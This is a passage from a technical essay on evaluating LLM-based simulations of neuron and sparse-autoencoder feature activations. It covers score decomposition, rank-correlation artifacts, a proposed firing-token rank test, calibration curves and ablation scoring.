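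OpenAI's files list each neuron's five top-activating passages first. A rule that predicts 1 throughout those five and 0 elsewhere has an average correlation of 0.227, and it scores higher than GPT-4's published simulations on 287 of the 400 neurons. Replacing the 1s and 0s with each passage's true average activation raises the score to 0.288, the highest possible for a prediction that gives every token in a passage the same value. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the passages, so it can't have used this rule. But it could have recognised relevant passages from their content and given moderate values to many of their tokens, which would have raised its score.

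The formula that split a score into firing and strength can separate these two kinds of skill as well. Chen applies it with tokens grouped by passage:

$$r = \hat\eta\,\eta\,r_b + r_w\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)}$$

The symbols mean the same as before, except that passages replace the firing and silent groups. The new symbol, r_b, is the correlation between the real and predicted passage averages, weighted by passage length. The r_b term measures how well the simulation tells passages apart, and the r_w term measures how well it predicts activations within them.

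| Average over 400 neurons | GPT-4 | Jev, 10 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Overall correlation, r | 0.160 | 0.197 |
| Correlation within passages, r_w | 0.143 | 0.165 |
| Correlation of passage averages, r_b | 0.270 | 0.322 |
| Spread of predicted passage averages, η̂ | 0.296 | 0.393 |

About 0.027 of Jev's 0.037 lead comes from the between-passage term and 0.010 from the within-passage term. The last row of the table suggests why. Other things being equal, raising η̂ from 0.296 to 0.393 increases the between-passage term by a third and reduces the within-passage term by only 4 per cent. A simulator can therefore improve its score by exaggerating the differences between passages, as long as it ranks the passages roughly correctly. Chen did not detect Jev's lead in rank correlation. The lead also does not seem to come from access to later text. Jev had whole passages while GPT-4 had only the text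 up to each token, but on a subset of 100 neurons, hiding the later text from Jev lowered its score only from 0.185 to 0.182.

The cue could also explain why ten levels beat two on neurons. With a level for "a very faint, incidental connection", Jev can assign small positive values to ordinary words in a relevant passage, where the two-level rubric would push them towards zero. This would raise the averages of the relevant passages, and therefore the term between passages. The ten-level rubric had no advantage on the joined SAE passages, where this effect would be weaker because every passage contains at least one excerpt from the feature. Applying the formula to Jev's two-level predictions would test this conjecture, but the paper reports the split only for the ten-level rubric.

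On the natural windows, by contrast, most of Jev's score came from inside the windows. Of its 0.331, 0.285 came from there and 0.045 from differences between windows. With shuffled explanations it scored only 0.013, so Jev evidently can use an explanation to tell one token from another. But the 0.285 still combines the ability to tell firing tokens from silent ones with the ability to predict how strongly they fire. A simulator that found the firing tokens and gave them all the same value would also earn most of its score inside the windows. Splitting the score by window therefore separates out the differences between windows but doesn't isolate the ability to predict firing strength.

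### Other choices move the score more

An effect of 0.02 is small compared with what other parts of the procedure can do. van der Ben and colleagues varied five things in turn: the body of text, the random draw of examples from it, the model writing the explanations, the wording of the explanations, and the type of SAE. For each draw they picked ten of a feature's 100 strongest passages at random, then generated and scored a new explanation. These are the averages over features of Pythia-160M, with simulation measured by correlation and the other two by AUROC:

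| Draw | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.206 | 0.611 | 0.536 |
| 2 | 0.273 | 0.617 | 0.538 |
| 3 | 0.522 | 0.629 | 0.543 |
| 4 | 0.081 | 0.618 | 0.534 |
| 5 | −0.124 | 0.616 | 0.542 |

Average simulation scores were not stable under repeated draws, although the paper describes average scores as stable across most conditions. With about 239 features, an average of −0.124 is about eight standard errors below zero, so chance variation in individual features can't explain it, and something must have affected many features at once. For one feature, the five draws produced nearly identical explanations, but its simulation score ranged from −0.177 to 0.729 while its detection score stayed at 0.650. van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise came from the test passages rather than the explanations.

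By the paper's estimate, the draw accounts for about half of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia (50 per cent in its table, 59 per cent in its text), the body of text for another 38 per cent, and the type of SAE for about 2 per cent. On the larger Apertus-8B, the figures are 47, 39 and 3 per cent.

They also measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between features. On Pythia, under repeated draws, it was −0.021 for simulation, 0.178 for detection and 0.349 for fuzzing, all poor. When only the wording of the explanation changed, it rose to 0.860 for simulation and 0.824 for detection but fell to 0.240 for fuzzing. Yes-or-no scoring is therefore not always more reliable than simulation. The fuzzing scores were also close together, which leaves few differences between features for any measure of reliability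 to detect.

These figures may exaggerate how unstable ordinary simulation is. If the simulator followed the printed prompt and returned one number per text, each correlation was calculated from far fewer points than a token-by-token score would be. Still, they show why a graded score from one study can't usefully be compared with a yes-or-no score from another. The averages in the table differ by up to 0.65, more than thirty times the effect of Jev's extra levels on neurons. Chen could detect that effect only because each rubric was tested on the same neurons, explanations and passages.

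### Human ratings and costs

Paulo and colleagues found that human ratings correlated slightly better with fuzzing scores (0.69) than with simulation scores (0.60) or detection scores (0.59). With only 81 explanations, the gap between fuzzing and simulation could easily be due to chance. A rough test gives a p-value of about 0.12, assuming the two scores correlate at 0.75, as they did in the larger sample.

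When Paulo and colleagues replaced Llama 70B with the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulator for 100 features, simulation scores rose on average, and their correlation with scores from fuzzing, a yes-or-no test, rose from 0.69 to 0.75. The higher correlation would make sense if Claude were mainly better at finding the tokens on which a feature fires, although a sample of 100 features can't establish that.

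Claude simulated better than Llama, but the two models gave similar fuzzing and detection scores. The paper therefore suggests comparing the price of fuzzing with Llama to that of simulation with Claude. For 100,000 features, fuzzing would cost $676 and simulation $31,500, even with the cheaper all-at-once method, which needs probabilities that Claude's provider does not make available.

Jev charges for input, and the input repeats the rubric for every token, so adding levels to the rubric raises the cost. Chen estimates $931 for 100,000 features with two levels and $2,222 with ten, at 100 passages of 32 tokens per feature. Four levels would cost about $1,300 at the same rate. For the price of ten levels, a researcher could use two levels on nearly 240 passages per feature instead of 100. Because scores depend so much on which passages are drawn, the extra passages may well be a better use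 of the money than the extra levels. Detection, which uses one question per passage, would cost only $58.

The same trade-off doesn't arise with an ordinary language model that outputs digits, because a single pass gives the probabilities of all eleven numbers. Discarding nine of them wouldn't save any computation.

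## Testing rank agreement among firing tokens

Every simulation score so far rises when the simulator tells firing tokens from silent ones, which makes it hard to see whether the simulator can also tell strong firing from weak. Testing this requires ranking only the tokens on which the unit fires. Rank correlation over all tokens depends even less on strength than Pearson correlation does, because it uses only the order of the activations and nearly all the tokens are silent.

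### Why ranking every token fails

Take an SAE feature that fires on a fraction p of tokens, at a different strength each time, and a yes-or-no prediction that is always right about firing. Rank all the tokens by real activation and divide the ranks by the number of tokens, so that they run from 0 to 1. The silent tokens tie and share the average rank (1−p)/2. The firing tokens fill the ranks from 1−p to 1 and average 1−p/2. The two averages are always exactly ½ apart, so the difference between the groups contributes p(1−p)/4 to the variance of the ranks. Within the firing group the ranks spread evenly over a width of p, which has a variance of p²/12 and contributes p³/12 overall. The yes-or-no prediction captures the first part and none of the second:

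$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)/4}{p(1-p)/4 + p^3/12}} = \sqrt{\frac{3(1-p)}{3(1-p)+p^2}}$$

At p = 0.02 this is 0.9999. A simulator that also ranked every firing token correctly would score 1, and one that ranked them in reverse would score 0.9997, a difference too small to detect in practice.

This calculation assumes that the simulator gives every silent token the same value. The usual read-out averages over eleven probabilities, so it might give one silent token 0.01 and another 0.03, and Spearman correlation ranks them differently. If all the predicted values differ, a simulator that orders the firing tokens perfectly and puts them above all the silent ones scores √(3p(1−p) + p³), or 0.24 at p = 0.02. Its score would be far lower than that of the yes-or-no prediction, although its predictions contain more information. Rounding the predicted values to whole numbers before ranking removes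 most of this artifact.

Neurons have the opposite problem. Their real activations are rarely exactly zero, so tokens that barely activate the neuron don't tie, and their mostly meaningless order dominates the result. GPT-2's activation function turns an input of −0.75 into about −0.17, its lowest possible output, but an input of −3 into about −0.004. A token that pushes the neuron far from firing can therefore rank above one that leaves it close to firing.

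The table gives the Spearman correlation over all tokens at p = 0.02 for simulators that are always right about firing:

| What the simulator predicts | Silent tokens tie in the real activations (SAE feature) | Silent tokens all differ (neuron) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.9999 | 0.24 |
| Right order among firing tokens, zero elsewhere | 1 | 0.24 |
| Right order among firing tokens, random small values elsewhere | 0.24 | 0.06 |

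The first two rows are nearly identical in both columns, so the score hardly depends on whether the simulator can predict firing strength, though it depends heavily on what happens to the silent tokens.

### The published Spearman results

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues scored their SAE features by Spearman correlation. They objected that a set of top and random excerpts mainly tests whether a model can tell a feature's large activations from zero, so they built a more varied set of 60 nine-token excerpts. Six came from the strongest activations, 24 from twelve weaker activation intervals and 10 from random text. The other 20 showed the feature's top-activating tokens in other contexts. Claude 2 predicted a value from 0 to 9 for each of the 540 tokens. Features scored much better than neurons, and Pearson correlation gave almost identical results.

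The wider sampling lets weak activations count, but a ranking of all 540 tokens still shows little about how well the simulator predicts strength. If each excerpt from the activation intervals had two firing tokens and the others had none, the fraction of tokens that fire, p, would be 0.11. Perfectly predicting whether each token fires, with no information about how strongly, would then score 0.998. The features' advantage over neurons could therefore come entirely from better predictions of where they fire.

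On the 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, Chen reports an average Spearman correlation of 0.074 for Jev with ten levels and 0.083 for GPT-4. GPT-4 was higher on 220 neurons and Jev on 180 (p = 0.051). With four levels, Jev fell 0.016 behind GPT-4 (p = 0.014). Even a simulator that knew exactly which tokens fire and how strongly would score only 0.06 in the bottom right of the table, so these results do not show that neither simulator can rank strengths, or that GPT-4 ranks them slightly better. The share of firing tokens in OpenAI's test text is probably higher than the 2 per cent assumed there, but at 10 per cent the same simulator would still score only 0.27.

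Jev's predictions also vary slightly between runs. When Chen reran it on identical inputs from SAE features, fewer than 10 per cent of its token values were exactly the same, although the two runs had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.995. Shifts this small barely affect the Pearson correlation, but they can reorder thousands of predicted values that are all close to zero.

The interpretation of the Spearman values also depends on how small and negative activations were handled before ranking, which the paper doesn't describe. If the ranking used the whole numbers given to the explainer, most near-silent tokens would tie and the left column of the table would apply. Otherwise, the right column would apply. Anyone with the stored files could check by looking for negative values and counting ties.

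The stored values also contain an error. According to OpenAI's notes on the data, copied on the software directory Ecosyste.ms, the researchers ran the GPT-2 models with an optimised version of the activation function instead of the original. On GPT-2 small, this shifted activations by a median of 0.009 and by 0.084 at the 99th percentile. An error of 0.009 is negligible for an activation of 5, but negative activations all lie within 0.17 of zero, so the same error could change the order of many near-silent tokens.

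### The firing-only test

A better test leaves the silent tokens out:

1. Draw new text at random and record the unit's real activation on every token. Use no passage that the explainer saw or that helped to select the explanation.
2. Fix the firing threshold before looking at any predictions. For an SAE feature it is zero.
3. Have the simulator predict every token of the sampled passages, then keep only the tokens on which the unit really fires, including any that the simulator missed.
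4. For each unit separately, compute the rank correlation between predicted values and real activations on those tokens.
5. Average over units, counting each unit once.

Existing software doesn't always keep the explainer's examples out of the test. Chen found that delphi, EleutherAI's scoring software, resets its random seed between drawing the explainer's examples and the test examples, so the explainer had already received 10 of the 50 test examples for every feature.

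A rank test should also use several random draws and report how much the results differ. When van der Ben and colleagues repeated their draws, the ten features with the highest simulation scores on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as chance would produce. Part of this mismatch came from redrawing the explainer's examples as well.

For a rare feature, most random passages contain no firing tokens, so they can't be used to test rank agreement. Researchers can discard those passages and sample at random from the rest, which gives every firing token the same chance of selection. Taking only the passages with the strongest activations would narrow the range of strengths, while sampling evenly across the range would include more strong activations than ordinary text does. Bricken and colleagues used importance weights to reduce the influence of tokens that their sampling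 overrepresented.

The threshold for counting a neuron as firing should be well above the errors in its activations. For GPT-2 small, the 99.9th percentile of the activation-function error was 0.17, so a threshold of 0.1 would include some tokens only because of error. A higher threshold also excludes real but weak activations, so it makes sense to report results at two or three thresholds.

Spearman correlation is adequate if the predicted values have few ties. If the simulator uses only a few whole numbers, Kendall's tau-b is easier to interpret, because it counts pairs of tokens. Let C be the number of pairs that the simulator puts in the right order and D the number it puts in the wrong order:

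$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(n_0-n_1)(n_0-n_2)}}$$

Here n₀ is the total number of pairs, n₁ is the number of pairs tied in the real activations, and n₂ is the number tied in the predictions.

Both measures are undefined when the simulator gives every firing token the same number. Bricken and colleagues scored constant predictions as zero, and the same rule should apply to the firing-only test. A perfect yes-or-no simulator would give every firing token the same value, so dropping units with constant predictions would remove the clearest failures to predict strength and raise the average.

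### Eight tokens by hand

Add five invented tokens from other sentences to the three on which the weather feature fired:

| Token | Real activation | Predicted value | Real rank | Predicted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tornado | 10 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| hurricane | 8 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| storm | 6 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| front | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| wind | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| rain | 3 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Drizzle | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
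| fog | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3.5 |

The average rank is 4.5 in both columns. Subtracting 4.5 from every rank and multiplying each token's two results gives products that sum to 25.5. The squared differences from 4.5 sum to 42 for the real ranks and 41.5 for the predicted ones, so the Spearman correlation is 25.5 / √(42 × 41.5), or 0.61. The simulator orders 19 of the 28 pairs of tokens correctly and 8 incorrectly, and ties one, so tau-b is 11 / √(28 × 27), or 0.40.

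Keeping the tokens with a predicted value above zero, rather than those with a real activation above zero, would raise the Spearman correlation to 0.80. It would drop "front", the simulator's worst mistake about strength, because the simulator predicted zero there. It would also add "flooded", which has a predicted value of 4 but a real activation of zero, and so tests whether the neuron fires rather than how strongly. Each simulator would also be tested on a different set of tokens, and one that predicted firing only in obvious cases would get an easier test. Selecting on real activations avoids this problem because all simulators are tested on the same tokens.

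A correlation of 0.61 still doesn't show that the graded values beat a yes-or-no prediction. If predicted values of 7 or more become "yes" and the rest "no", the "yes" tokens are "tornado", "hurricane" and "storm", the three on which the neuron fires most strongly, and the Spearman correlation is 0.85. The graded values do worse because of how they order tokens on the same side of the cutoff. The simulator correctly orders all fifteen pairs with one token on each side. On the other thirteen pairs, where only graded values could help, it gets four right and eight wrong, so its net success at ordering tokens by strength comes from a distinction that a yes-or-no prediction could also make.

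When there are many firing tokens, a yes/no prediction that says "yes" only to the stronger half has a rank correlation of 0.87 with the true activations, so even a high score for the simulation should be compared with that of a yes/no prediction. The cutoff here was chosen using the true activations. A real test should choose the cutoff on one set of passages, then check on another set whether the simulation's graded values correctly order more than half of the pairs that the cutoff leaves tied.

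### Controls

Randomly permuting the predicted values among a unit's firing tokens shows how much rank agreement chance would produce, because it keeps the same values and ties but breaks their connection to the real activations. Repeating this a thousand times for every unit, and averaging the agreement over units each time, gives a range of averages expected by chance. If the simulator has learned anything about the order of the activations, the average for its original predictions should fall outside that range.

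Shuffled explanations test whether the order comes from the explanation. A simulator might give higher values to dramatic words whatever the explanation says, and some features might happen to respond more strongly to those words. An unrelated feature's explanation is a weak control because the simulator will predict zero for most tokens, leaving few to rank. A similar feature's explanation would be a stronger control. Bricken and colleagues found suitable groups, such as three features for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. One fired mostly on the letters, one on the digits, and the third on strings that encode ordinary text. Swapping explanations within such a group would give the simulator roughly the right subject but the wrong details.

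Token identity gives a baseline that uses no explanation. The predicted value for each token is the unit's average activation on that token in separate text. Bills and colleagues ran token-lookup baselines for GPT-2's neurons, and compared neurons with token baselines to find less trivial neurons, such as those for similes. Their release also lists the tokens with the highest average activations for each neuron.

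Without this baseline, a feature can get a high score just because it fires on one token and is easy to predict. When Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on their language model with its weights shuffled, the median simulation score was higher than for features from the properly trained model, because many of the shuffled model's features fired on just one token. All the firing tokens of such a feature are the same, so any rank agreement among them must come from the surrounding text.

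If the simulator and the lookup table both predict the order, a partial correlation shows what the simulator adds. With s for the correlation between the simulator's predicted values and the real activations, t for that between the lookup table and the real activations, and u for that between the simulator and the lookup table, it is

$$\frac{s - tu}{\sqrt{(1-t^2)(1-u^2)}}$$

If s is 0.4, t is 0.6 and u is 0.5, the partial correlation is 0.14. Most of the apparent skill at predicting strength would then come from knowing which words activate the unit more. Such knowledge can still be useful in an explanation, but it doesn't require understanding context.

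The simulator may also be ranking passages instead of tokens. Splitting the score by sequence exposed this problem in Chen's data. Counting only pairs of firing tokens from the same passage removes it, but requires passages long enough to contain several firing tokens. A position rule, such as "later tokens are stronger", is worth testing on the same pairs. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a feature for Arabic script may fire more strongly towards the end of a long Arabic string, and a simulator could predict that order from position alone.

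The margin of error should come from resampling whole passages with replacement and recalculating the average each time. Resampling individual tokens would treat five firing tokens from one hurricane report as five independent pieces of evidence.

### How many firing tokens?

If the simulator has no information about strength and the tokens are independent, the Spearman correlation for one unit varies around zero with a standard deviation of

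$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

where n is the number of firing tokens. For 50 tokens this is 0.14. For the eight weather tokens it is 0.38, so their correlation of 0.61 is not strong evidence of anything. A random ordering would do at least as well about 6 per cent of the time.

A test on a single unit needs about 30 firing tokens to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 at the usual 5 per cent significance level. It needs about 85 tokens for a correlation of 0.3 and about 200 for 0.2.

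Tokens from the same passage provide less evidence than these figures assume. For example, suppose 50 firing tokens come from ten passages, five from each, and differences between passages account for half of the variance in both the real and the predicted ranks. The variance of the correlation is then multiplied by 1 + 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2, so its standard deviation rises from 0.14 to 0.20. The 50 tokens provide about as much evidence as 25 independent ones.

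Averaging over units makes the test much more sensitive. Suppose 100 units have 50 independent firing tokens each, and their true correlations vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error of the average is then about 0.025, small enough to detect an average correlation of 0.07 with the same 80 per cent chance. Doubling the number of tokens per unit reduces the standard error only to 0.022, while doubling the number of units reduces it to 0.017. A study of simulators in general should therefore add units first, although a study of one explanation can only add tokens.

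Enough text is easy to get. The average feature in the SAEs of Paulo and colleagues fired on 0.2 to 0.45 per cent of tokens, so finding 50 firing tokens takes between 11,000 and 25,000 tokens of ordinary text. The model under study and its SAE have to process all of this text, but the simulator needs only the passages with firing tokens, of which there are at most 50. At 64 tokens per passage, that is at most 3,200 tokens per feature, five times what Cunningham and colleagues used.

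A first test could use Chen's natural windows, which need no new predictions and include five activating windows for nearly all 49 features. If each feature has ten firing tokens in these windows, and true correlations differ little between features, the standard error of the average correlation would be about 0.05. The test could then detect an average correlation of 0.13 or more, but it would be too imprecise to judge any one feature. For neurons, Ecosyste.ms's copy of OpenAI's notes lists stored activations from the top, from several quantiles and from random text. These would cover weak and moderate firing, but a simulator would have to predict them first.

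### When confidence follows strength

Even if a positive result survived all these controls, the rank agreement could come from the simulator's confidence that the neuron fires rather than an estimate of strength, provided that stronger activations are also clearer examples. A manual study by Bricken and colleagues suggests that they often are. An annotator who didn't know whether each unit was a feature or a neuron rated 412 activation intervals from 162 units. For features, the intervals with higher activations fitted the interpretations better than those with lower activations.

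A simulator's eleven stored probabilities allow a partial check of whether the rank agreement comes from its confidence that the unit fires. For each firing token, we can compute that confidence, 1 − P(0), and the predicted magnitude given firing, then compare only pairs of tokens with nearly equal confidence. If the token with the higher predicted magnitude also has the stronger real activation in clearly more than half of these pairs, confidence can't be the reason. If the proportion is close to half, the rank agreement probably came from confidence.

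The check can fail if the simulator gives middling numbers when it is uncertain. Asking the same model a separate yes-or-no question about each token would give a second measure of confidence that doesn't depend on how the model uses the scale. The most informative pairs would be those where the token that fits better has the weaker activation, such as "Drizzle", an obvious weather word with a weak activation, and "front", an ambiguous one with a stronger activation. In the invented data, the simulator gave "Drizzle" a 3 and "front" a 0, as a simulator that tracked only confidence would.

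## Testing calibration and substituting predictions into the network

A simulator could put every firing token in the right order and still be badly wrong about how strongly the unit fires. If the weather feature's activations of 2, 4 and 8 came with predicted values of 8, 9 and 10, the rank correlation would be perfect, but drizzle would look almost as strong as a hurricane. These predictions lack calibration. A simulator is calibrated for a unit if, among all the tokens with the same predicted value v, the real activations average v:

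$$E[A \mid \hat A = v] = v$$

Here A is the real activation on the scale from 0 to 10. Calibration is defined by averages, so a simulator can be calibrated at 4 even if half of the tokens for which it predicts 4 activate the unit at 8 and the other half don't activate it at all.

A simulator can be perfectly calibrated but useless, for example if it predicts the average activation of 1.4 for every token in the weather sentence. Calibration also depends on the unit's maximum, which sets the top of the scale. If a larger search of the corpus raises the maximum raw activation from 5 to 8, a token's score drops from 4 to 2.5, even though neither the feature nor the simulator has changed. An error by a constant factor is therefore the least interesting kind of miscalibration.

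### Why the simulation score misses it

Because multiplying every predicted value by a positive constant leaves the correlation unchanged, the simulation score cannot reveal a wrong scale. A measure that is sensitive to scale is R², the share of the variance that the predictions explain as they stand:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_t (a_t-\hat a_t)^2}{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}$$

For the weather sentence, R² is 0.70 for the original predictions and −9.5 when they are all tripled. A negative value means that predicting the average activation everywhere would be more accurate.

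Only linear rescaling of the predictions leaves the correlation unchanged. As Chen notes, other transformations that keep the predictions in the same order generally change it. For instance, squaring the weather predictions raises the correlation from 0.92 to 0.95 without adding any information, because it shrinks the mistaken 4 on "flooded" relative to the 9 on "hurricane". Nonlinear rescaling can therefore raise or lower the simulation score.

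### The linear fit and the variance explained

Bills and colleagues needed predictions on the same scale as the real activations for their second scoring method, which puts the predictions into the network. They used a straight line, ĉ = câ + d, with constants that *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* sets out as

$$c = r\,\frac{\sigma_a}{\sigma_{\hat a}}, \qquad d = \bar a - c\,\bar{\hat a}$$

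where σ_a and σ_â are the standard deviations of the real and predicted values. This is ordinary least-squares regression, so no other straight line gives a smaller squared error. The error that remains is

$$\sigma_a^2 + c^2\sigma_{\hat a}^2 - 2c\,r\,\sigma_a\sigma_{\hat a} = \sigma_a^2(1-r^2)$$

so the share of variance explained after the fit is r².

For the weather sentence, c is 0.79 and d is −0.26. The predicted 9 on "hurricane" becomes 6.8, and the variance explained rises from 70 to 84 per cent. A predicted 0 becomes −0.26, but an SAE feature can't be negative, so a straight line is only a rough form of calibration.

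Typical scores are much lower once squared to give the share of variance explained. GPT-4's average score on Chen's 400 neurons was 0.160, and at that score the predictions explain 2.6 per cent of a neuron's variance. The average of the squared scores would be higher than 2.6 per cent, because squaring gives extra weight to the well-explained neurons. At a score of 0.160, the rescaled predictions also have a standard deviation only 16 per cent as large as that of the real activations, so they stay close to the average. A neuron with a score of 0.8, the level at which OpenAI took an explanation to account for most of the top-activating behaviour, still has 36 per cent of its variance unexplained.

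### Drawing the calibration curve

One can check calibration directly by rounding the predicted values to whole numbers, grouping the tokens by rounded prediction, and plotting each group's average real activation against that prediction. A calibrated simulator's curve lies on the diagonal. If a simulator predicts 2 for a third of the test tokens, 5 for another third and 8 for the rest, and the real activations in those groups average 0.3, 1.2 and 2.4, the curve rises but stays far below the diagonal.

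The curve also divides the squared error into a part that relabelling the levels would remove and a part that it would not:

$$E\big[(A-\hat A)^2\big] = E\big[(\hat A - E[A\mid\hat A])^2\big] + E\big[\mathrm{Var}(A\mid\hat A)\big]$$

In the example, the predicted values are 2, 5 and 8, and the averages are 0.3, 1.2 and 2.4. The differences of 1.7, 3.8 and 5.6 add 16.2 to the mean squared error, and replacing each predicted value with its average removes that amount. The rest of the error comes from differences among tokens at the same level, which changing the predicted values can't reduce.

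The new labels must be fitted and tested on different text, or chance differences between the groups will be mistaken for calibration. The test splits the passages into two halves, keeping each passage whole. A straight line and a monotone curve, which can rise in steps of any size but never fall, are fitted on one half. The usual method for the monotone curve starts from the group averages and merges neighbouring groups whenever the higher level has the lower average. If levels 3 and 4 have equal numbers of tokens and average 1.1 and 0.8, both get 0.95. The squared errors of the raw predictions, the line and the monotone curve are then compared on the other half.

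If the line does much better than the raw predictions and the monotone curve does no better than the line, only the scale was wrong. If the monotone curve does clearly better than the line, the steps between levels are uneven. For example, a simulator might assign 1 to 6 to tokens that almost never activate the unit, so that only the differences between levels 7 to 10 are useful. If neither fit predicts activations better than their average does, the predicted values contain no usable information about that unit, however high the correlation was on the first half.

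The calibration curve depends on the choice of text. Suppose 40 per cent of the tokens at level 4 activate the unit in a top-and-random set, where the ratio of firing to silent tokens is ten times that in ordinary text. If the firing and silent tokens are otherwise of the same kinds in both, the odds of firing at level 4 drop from 2 to 3 in the set to 2 to 30 in ordinary text, a probability of 6 per cent. A simulator calibrated on one kind of text will be far off on the other. Calibration curves should therefore come from randomly sampled text, or from text reweighted to match it.

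A single unit rarely has enough tokens at the higher levels, but pooling many units can create a slope that no individual unit has. Some units are close to their maximum whenever they fire, while others rarely come near it. If the simulator gives higher values to the first kind, the pooled curve will rise even if the predicted values contain no information about strength within any unit. Dividing each unit's activations by its own average firing strength removes this effect.

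### Separating the chance of firing from the strength

For an SAE feature, the split of an average activation into a chance of firing and a strength also applies at each level of the calibration curve:

$$E[A\mid\hat A=v] = q(v)\,m(v)$$

where q(v) is the share of tokens at level v on which the feature fires, and m(v) is its average activation on those tokens. (For a neuron, the average activation of the tokens below the threshold contributes a further term, (1−q) times that average.) The same calibration curve can come from very different combinations of q and m. Here are two that both give 0.3, 1.2 and 2.4:

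| Predicted level | Overall average | Feature A: chance of firing | Feature A: strength when firing | Feature B: chance of firing | Feature B: strength when firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.4 | 6 |

Feature A always averages 3 when it fires. It is eight times as likely to fire when the predicted value is 8 as when it is 2, but it fires no more strongly, so the predictions indicate only how likely it is to fire. For feature B, they indicate only how strongly it will fire if it does. Neither the overall curve nor a straight or monotone fit to it distinguishes these two cases.

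Real features probably fall somewhere in between. The eightfold rise in the overall average from level 2 to level 8 is the increase in q multiplied by the increase in m. If q rose fourfold and m twofold, confidence would account for two thirds of the rise on a logarithmic scale, since 8 is 2³ and 4 is 2².

Estimating the curve for m takes more text than estimating the curve for q, because only firing tokens count towards m. With 100 tokens at each level, the estimate of q at level 5 for feature A has a standard error of about 0.05, small enough to distinguish 0.4 from 0.1 or 0.8. But the estimate of m at level 2 would use only about ten tokens. Level 0 should be checked too, even though its average is tiny. If 20,000 tokens have a predicted value of 0 and the feature fires on 0.2 per cent of them, the simulator has missed 40 firing tokens, possibly as many as it found.

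If a simulator makes its probabilities available, researchers can check confidence and strength separately, whereas grouping tokens by predicted value merges the two. They can group tokens by 1 − P(0), the predicted probability of firing, and see whether tokens with a value of 0.4 activate the feature 40 per cent of the time. They can then group the tokens that fired by predicted magnitude given firing and plot each group's average real activation, which would give a flat curve for feature A.

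A rising curve for m shows that the levels predict strength. They could still do so only because they reflect confidence, so this test must also compare tokens with equal confidence, as the rank test does.

### Do graded values beat their own cutoff?

A simulator's graded values should at least predict unseen activations better than a yes-or-no version of the same values. To test this, we can fit both versions on one half of the text and compare them on the other, using the same halves as before. For the graded version, we fit the monotone curve. For the yes-or-no version, we split the tokens at a cutoff and predict the average activation of each group, choosing the cutoff that gives the smallest squared error. We then compare how much variance the two versions explain on the other half, separately for each unit.

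A win for the graded values is less informative than it seems. If the calibration curve is a straight line, the correlation of the yes-or-no version b with the real activations is

$$\mathrm{corr}(a,b) = r\cdot\mathrm{corr}(\hat a,b)$$

and the second factor is below 1 whenever the predicted values take more than two levels. So any simulator with a straight rising curve beats its own cutoff, including one whose values are pure confidence. The formula also gives the size of the loss. The best cutoff keeps about 80 per cent of the correlation if the predicted values follow a bell curve or an exponential distribution, and 87 per cent if they are spread evenly. GPT-4's 0.160 would drop to between 0.13 and 0.14. Real predicted values cluster heavily at zero, which could make the loss smaller.

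Adding a third prediction makes the comparison more useful. It keeps the simulator's graded chance of firing, q(v), but multiplies it by the unit's average firing strength, the same number at every level. The full monotone curve differs from this prediction only in allowing strength to vary with the level. For the two invented features, if every firing token at a given level has exactly the strength in the table, the shares of variance explained are:

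| Prediction | Feature A (levels track firing) | Feature B (levels track strength) |
|---|---|---|
| Best yes-or-no cutoff | 27% | 14% |
| Graded chance of firing, constant strength | 33% | 0% |
| Full calibration curve | 33% | 17% |

The full curve beats the cutoff by 6 percentage points on feature A and by only 3 on feature B, so this simple comparison ranks feature A higher even though the simulator has no information about A's strength. Comparing the full curve with the constant-strength prediction gives the right answer for both features, with a gap of 0 points on A and 17 on B.

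OpenAI's stored predictions for GPT-2's neurons would be enough for a first attempt, although they come from a mix of top-activating and random text. Each neuron has too few firing tokens for its own calibration curve, but dividing each neuron's values by its average firing strength and then pooling the neurons would give a usable estimate of the typical gap between predicted and actual firing strength.

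### Putting the predictions into the network

Accuracy in predicting activations is only worth something if the differences matter to the model. Atkinson and Feucht, drawing on the criticisms by Huang and colleagues, argue that predicting activations is not enough and that evaluation should intervene in the model. The second method of Bills and colleagues, ablation scoring, does this. It runs the model on a text, replaces the neuron's real activation on every token with the rescaled predicted value, and measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move from the original ones. For comparison, it runs the model again with the neuron fixed at its average activation μ. Atkinson and Feucht give the score as

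$$1-\frac{E_x\big[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x,n=s(x))\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}{E_x\big[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x,n=\mu)\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}$$

Here m(x) is the model's output on text x, and n = s(x) means that the predictions s(x) replace the activations of neuron n. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical. AvgJSD is its average over the tokens. If fixing the neuron at its average changes the output by 0.010 and using the predictions changes it by 0.008, the score is 0.2. The score is 1 for a perfect simulation and below 0 for one that changes the output more than using the average does.

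The method needs the linear fit first because this test is sensitive to scale. Predictions ten times too large could push the model far from its normal behaviour even if they correlated perfectly with the real activations.

A short calculation suggests why Bills and colleagues found that correlation tracked the ablation score reasonably well. For a small error δ in the activation, the divergence is roughly proportional to δ². If the proportion is about the same on every token, the score becomes

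$$1-\frac{E[(s-a)^2]}{E[(\mu-a)^2]} \approx 1-(1-r^2) = r^2$$

A neuron with a correlation of 0.160 would then have an ablation score of about 0.026. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* reports that Bills and colleagues found ablation scores very close to zero for most neurons on random text, which is consistent with this estimate.

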